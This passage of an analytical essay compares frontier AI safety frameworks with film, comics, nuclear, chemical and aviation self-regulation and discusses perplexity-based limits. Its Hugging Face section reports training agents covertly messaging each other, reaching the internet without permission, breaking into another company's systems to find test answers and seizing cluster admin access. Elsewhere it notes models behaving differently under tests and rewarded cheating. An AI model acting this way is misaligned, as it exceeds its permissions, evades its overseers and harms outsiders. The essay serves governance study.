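The easiest safeguard is to publish a comparison of each new version with the last. Anthropic keeps a change log for its safety framework and has posted marked-up copies of several small revisions. It published its reasons for the February 2026 rewrite but no marked-up copy, although that was the revision readers most needed help with. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log and a justification for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

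A useful log would list every promise that became weaker, the evidence for the change, and the next model the old wording would have affected. For the May 2025 change on insiders, that model would have been Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released eight days later.

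## How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

The history of the film and comics codes is a guide to AI only if the industries are alike in the ways that decided the codes' fate. The argument for using it as a guide goes roughly like this:

1. The entertainment industries and frontier AI are alike in four ways. A few firms lead, they know more about their products than regulators do, they share a reputation, and they face a threat of law.
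2. Those four features explain what happened to the entertainment codes.
3. So AI frameworks will probably fare as the codes did.

The first premise is roughly right. The second is mostly wrong, although there is a way to repair it.

### The four shared features

Frontier AI resembles film and video games in being concentrated in a few companies. Five companies controlled most of the big-city first-run theatres in 1945, three make the main game consoles, and six signed the White House accord. Comics are a weaker match because they had many more publishers. The comparison holds for AI only if "frontier" means the very best models, since more companies can build a model that is slightly behind, and such a model may be as dangerous as last year's best.

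Cusumano and colleagues explain that self-regulation might be preferable because companies understand their own operations and may be more willing to obey rules that they wrote themselves and find reasonable. The argument from better knowledge was weak for the film Code, because a police chief who watched a film knew as much about its contents as the studio did. It is much stronger for AI, where a government without its own experts has to rely on the developers. This reliance makes self-regulation more likely to last, whether or not it works.

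A shared reputation helps explain why trade associations police their members. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. The comics industry met that description in 1954, and the AI industry does now. But when one company's failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. AI developers also compete on safety, so a company known for caution may win customers after a rival's accident.

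The threat of law has come and gone in all of these industries. AI companies have faced several state laws, a weak threat of a federal statute and, in June 2026, a sudden use of export controls.

### Why the features don't explain the outcomes

The studios gave up the film Code after 38 years, the broadcasters dropped theirs after 31, and game ratings are still in use. If these industries all had the same four features, those features can't explain why the schemes fared differently.

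The schemes differed in how much it cost companies to comply and in whether gatekeepers refused products outside the scheme. A better second premise would therefore be that companies follow an expensive voluntary rule when someone they depend on would otherwise refuse to deal with them.

AI developers currently have no such gatekeeper. If the repaired argument is right, they will keep the parts of their frameworks that are easy to follow and revise the burdensome ones. That is less reassuring than the film Code's 38-year survival. The prediction could still be wrong if AI differs from entertainment in a relevant way.

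### Harm to people outside the market

Experts still disagree about how much violent films and games harm their audiences. Frontier AI safety frameworks, by contrast, address disasters, such as a biological attack, that could kill people who have never used an AI model. Nobody has shown how likely such a disaster is, but its possible size changes what counts as good compliance.

In 2013, American shops refused to sell Mature-rated games to unaccompanied teenagers 87% of the time, which was a success by ordinary standards. If ten AI developers each independently had an 87% chance of following their own framework when they had a dangerous model, all ten would do so only about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). Even if each had a 99% chance, the chance that at least one would fail to do so would be almost one in ten.

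The size of the potential harm probably makes voluntary frameworks less likely to last in their present form. A catastrophe would put legislators under enormous pressure to replace them with law. Without one, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the safeguards are necessary, and a company that has spent years preparing for a disaster that didn't happen may decide it has been too careful.

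However, AI executives and their families could be among the victims of a catastrophe, and some of these executives plainly believe in the danger. The film executive Joe Schenck had no comparable reason to want the Production Code. Belief in the need for rules could therefore sustain an AI framework for longer than it sustained the film Code, though less worried competitors would still put pressure on the others.

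### What a reviewer can see

A film reviewer could see everything the public would see, and the film was the same whether or not a censor was watching. Games are harder to review. The ratings board missed the hidden scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* because players couldn't reach it without extra software.

Testers have to draw out an AI model's abilities by trying different instructions, giving it tools and more time, or training it further, and they may still miss an ability that a determined user later finds. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

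A reviewer who watches a whole film can bring the chance of an undetected nude scene close to zero, but a clean test result for an AI model can leave much more doubt. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is there, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 8% (0.06 ÷ 0.76). If the model recognises the test half the time and then performs badly, the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, and the same clean result leaves a chance of about 20% (0.18 ÷ 0.88).

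Breaches of a framework are harder to prove when outsiders can't easily see them, so the framework is less likely to restrain anyone. The difficulty of proving breaches may also help the framework remain formally in force. The film association had to make a public exception for *The Pawnbroker*, whose nude scenes anyone could see, whereas a developer can interpret an ambiguous test generously without anyone outside noticing.

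### The Hugging Face breach

Review before release was soon enough for films, but it may be too late for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was still testing the model mainly responsible and never intended to release it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal system during training in May, although they were supposed to work separately, and some got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff who responded did not know about the messages or did not understand what they meant. They repaired the system, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

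Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to a test, and obtained limited private data and credentials. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, about seven weeks after the company's staff first saw signs of trouble. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

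Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, and had reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and admitted its part the next day.

A review before release would have come too late for this model, or would never have happened. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the model's safeguards to test what it could do. Frontier safety frameworks depend on such tests, so checking for danger was itself dangerous in a way that reviewing a film never was.

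This difference makes self-regulation harder to sustain, because the rules have to govern daily work inside the company, which customers and distributors can't see. The public learned of this incident partly because the agents had a victim outside OpenAI that published what it knew. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, disclosure would have depended much more on the company. To its credit, OpenAI then released a detailed technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation. Evaluators embedded in the company might have recognised the signs in May, but only if somebody had shown them the right logs.

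### Limits based on perplexity

Some of these problems would shrink if companies could agree on a number to use in deciding when to stop. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Models read text in chunks called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model gives a probability to everything that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities, p, that it gave to the tokens that really came next:

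perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability rises to one in two. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms, as is usual.

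He proposed that developers promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The film studios had at least chosen a jury in 1930, though it consisted of their own producers.

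Companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of one in four. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If another company's system splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2, although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would wrongly look closer to any limit. Measuring every model per character on the same text would mostly solve this.

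Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but thought the score had three weaknesses as the basis for a limit.

A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score for predicting text, but get 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on the index against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

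Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing how they train a model so its score gets worse but its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was a trick or honest research.

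His third objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The Hugging Face breach gives this some support, because OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with a fixed perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit that every company obeyed could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to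 use, so a company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think most serious cheating would be discovered and companies could then improve the standard. This seems right, because a number is easier to check than a vague promise and so would make self-regulation more likely to last. But without an auditor who can read the training code and data, companies could nominally keep to the limit while their models far exceeded what it was meant to allow. Kaplan's suggestion to track models' abilities after training, their skill at evading monitors and their effect on AI research would close some of the gaps, but it would also bring back many of the difficult judgements that a single number makes unnecessary.

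### Foreign rivals and free speech

Foreign producers posed little threat to Hollywood in the 1930s because they needed American theatres to reach American audiences. A foreign AI developer can put its model weights online and reach almost everyone. Altman and Brockman write that countries increasingly see the most capable AI as vital to their security, so the officials who might threaten American developers with regulation also want those developers to win. Both factors make a strict voluntary code less likely to last in AI than in film or comics.

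How much foreign competition discourages a developer from delaying a model depends on the developer's lead. A developer six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival can delay one model by two months and stay in front, but three such delays would use up the lead if the rival did not slow down. Foreign competition is therefore a better reason to refuse an indefinite pause than to refuse a few weeks of extra testing, although companies can use it as an excuse for either.

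Free-speech law, by contrast, makes the threat of legislation more credible for AI developers than it was for game companies after 2011. *Burstyn* and *Brown* left legislators little power over the content of films and games, which removed much of the legal threat behind those industries' rules. The law on AI is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Rules about securing weights or testing models before internal use also look more like rules about conduct than about speech, though a ban on discussing some area of chemistry would be much harder to defend. Congress's greater power to legislate gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks, but it also makes it easier for a statute to replace them.

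### Nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

Other industries are closer to AI in the dangers they pose. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation, where industry bodies have helped improve safety.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams inspect and grade working plants about every two years. The grades are confidential, but the heads of the utilities learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

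INPO deals with catastrophic harm to outsiders and inspects work in progress instead of a finished product, so it is closer to what AI needs than a film seal is. Its members also have a very strong shared interest in safety, because an accident at one plant could lead the government to close them all. But INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close plants. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result when the Commission shut the plant down in 1987 after finding operators asleep. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and senior managers left.

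For much of INPO's history, the utilities also had local monopolies. They could share safety lessons without losing customers, and regulators often let them pass the cost on in electricity bills. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no assurance of recovering the cost.

Chemical companies compete with one another. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American industry's trade association began Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, already saw that each member might rely on the others to do the work.

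King and Lenox published the best-known test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the toxic releases that American plants have to report to the government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Members had not improved faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they had improved more slowly.

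The comparison with non-members was essential. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. If, for example, members had cut their releases by 30% while non-members cut theirs by 35%, anyone who looked only at members would have called the programme a success.

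King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". Lenox later warned that companies with poor records may join a programme to benefit from the reputation of those with good ones, that members may make less effort once they have joined, and that companies that stay out may still benefit from the industry's better reputation. The association could answer that its codes were new and that it later replaced them, adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification. According to the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

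This may be the closest match to the voluntary AI frameworks, which also ask competing companies to protect outsiders at their own expense and mostly lack penalties. It is also better evidence than anything from film, because King and Lenox had a comparison group and a common measure of harm. Nobody has either for AI, because most leading developers have a framework and no government collects figures on near-catastrophes as some do on toxic chemicals.

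In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report such incidents confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for accidentally breaking a rule if the person reports it promptly.

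The entertainment codes had no confidential system for reporting near misses because films don't have them, but AI training does. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving in May, and such a system might have passed what they saw to people who understood it, including people at other companies. But a reporting system doesn't stop anyone from doing something dangerous on purpose. It also works partly because the regulator can waive penalties. And reports about AI could reveal research that a company wants to keep from its rivals.

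The entertainment codes are better evidence than these three industries on how strongly companies will be tempted to break a rule. Film-goers wanted to see what the Code banned, and customers want the most capable AI model, which is often also the most dangerous. Customers don't want a badly run reactor or an airline with more near misses. Nuclear power and chemicals are better evidence on what it takes to protect outsiders once companies are tempted.

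### A handful of famous cases

Two of the five main entertainment schemes are still running. Even if the five were a random sample from a large number of industry codes, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would run from about 5% to 85%. The effective sample is smaller than five, because the film association ran two of the schemes and the comics and game industries could learn from the film industry's example.

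These codes are also not a random sample, and the way they were selected makes self-regulation look more powerful than it usually is. Historians write about the film Code because it shaped hundreds of famous films, and about the comics code because it destroyed a much-loved publisher. Codes that did nothing and disappeared are easy to miss. The comics code of 1948 would probably be forgotten if the stronger one had not followed it.

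Choosing only industries that wrote codes also leaves out those that did not. Cusumano and colleagues, who call their sample "small and exploratory", include airline booking systems. The airlines that owned these systems listed their own flights ahead of their rivals' until the federal government made rules against it in 1984. A sample with more such cases would give a gloomier view of how companies respond to the threat of law.

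For these reasons, counting how many codes survived is almost useless for predicting what will happen to AI frameworks. Comparisons within one case, such as between DC's newsstand and comics-shop titles, are more reliable. A better study would take every code that American trade associations adopted in a given period, such as the 1950s, including those now forgotten, and follow each code to its end.
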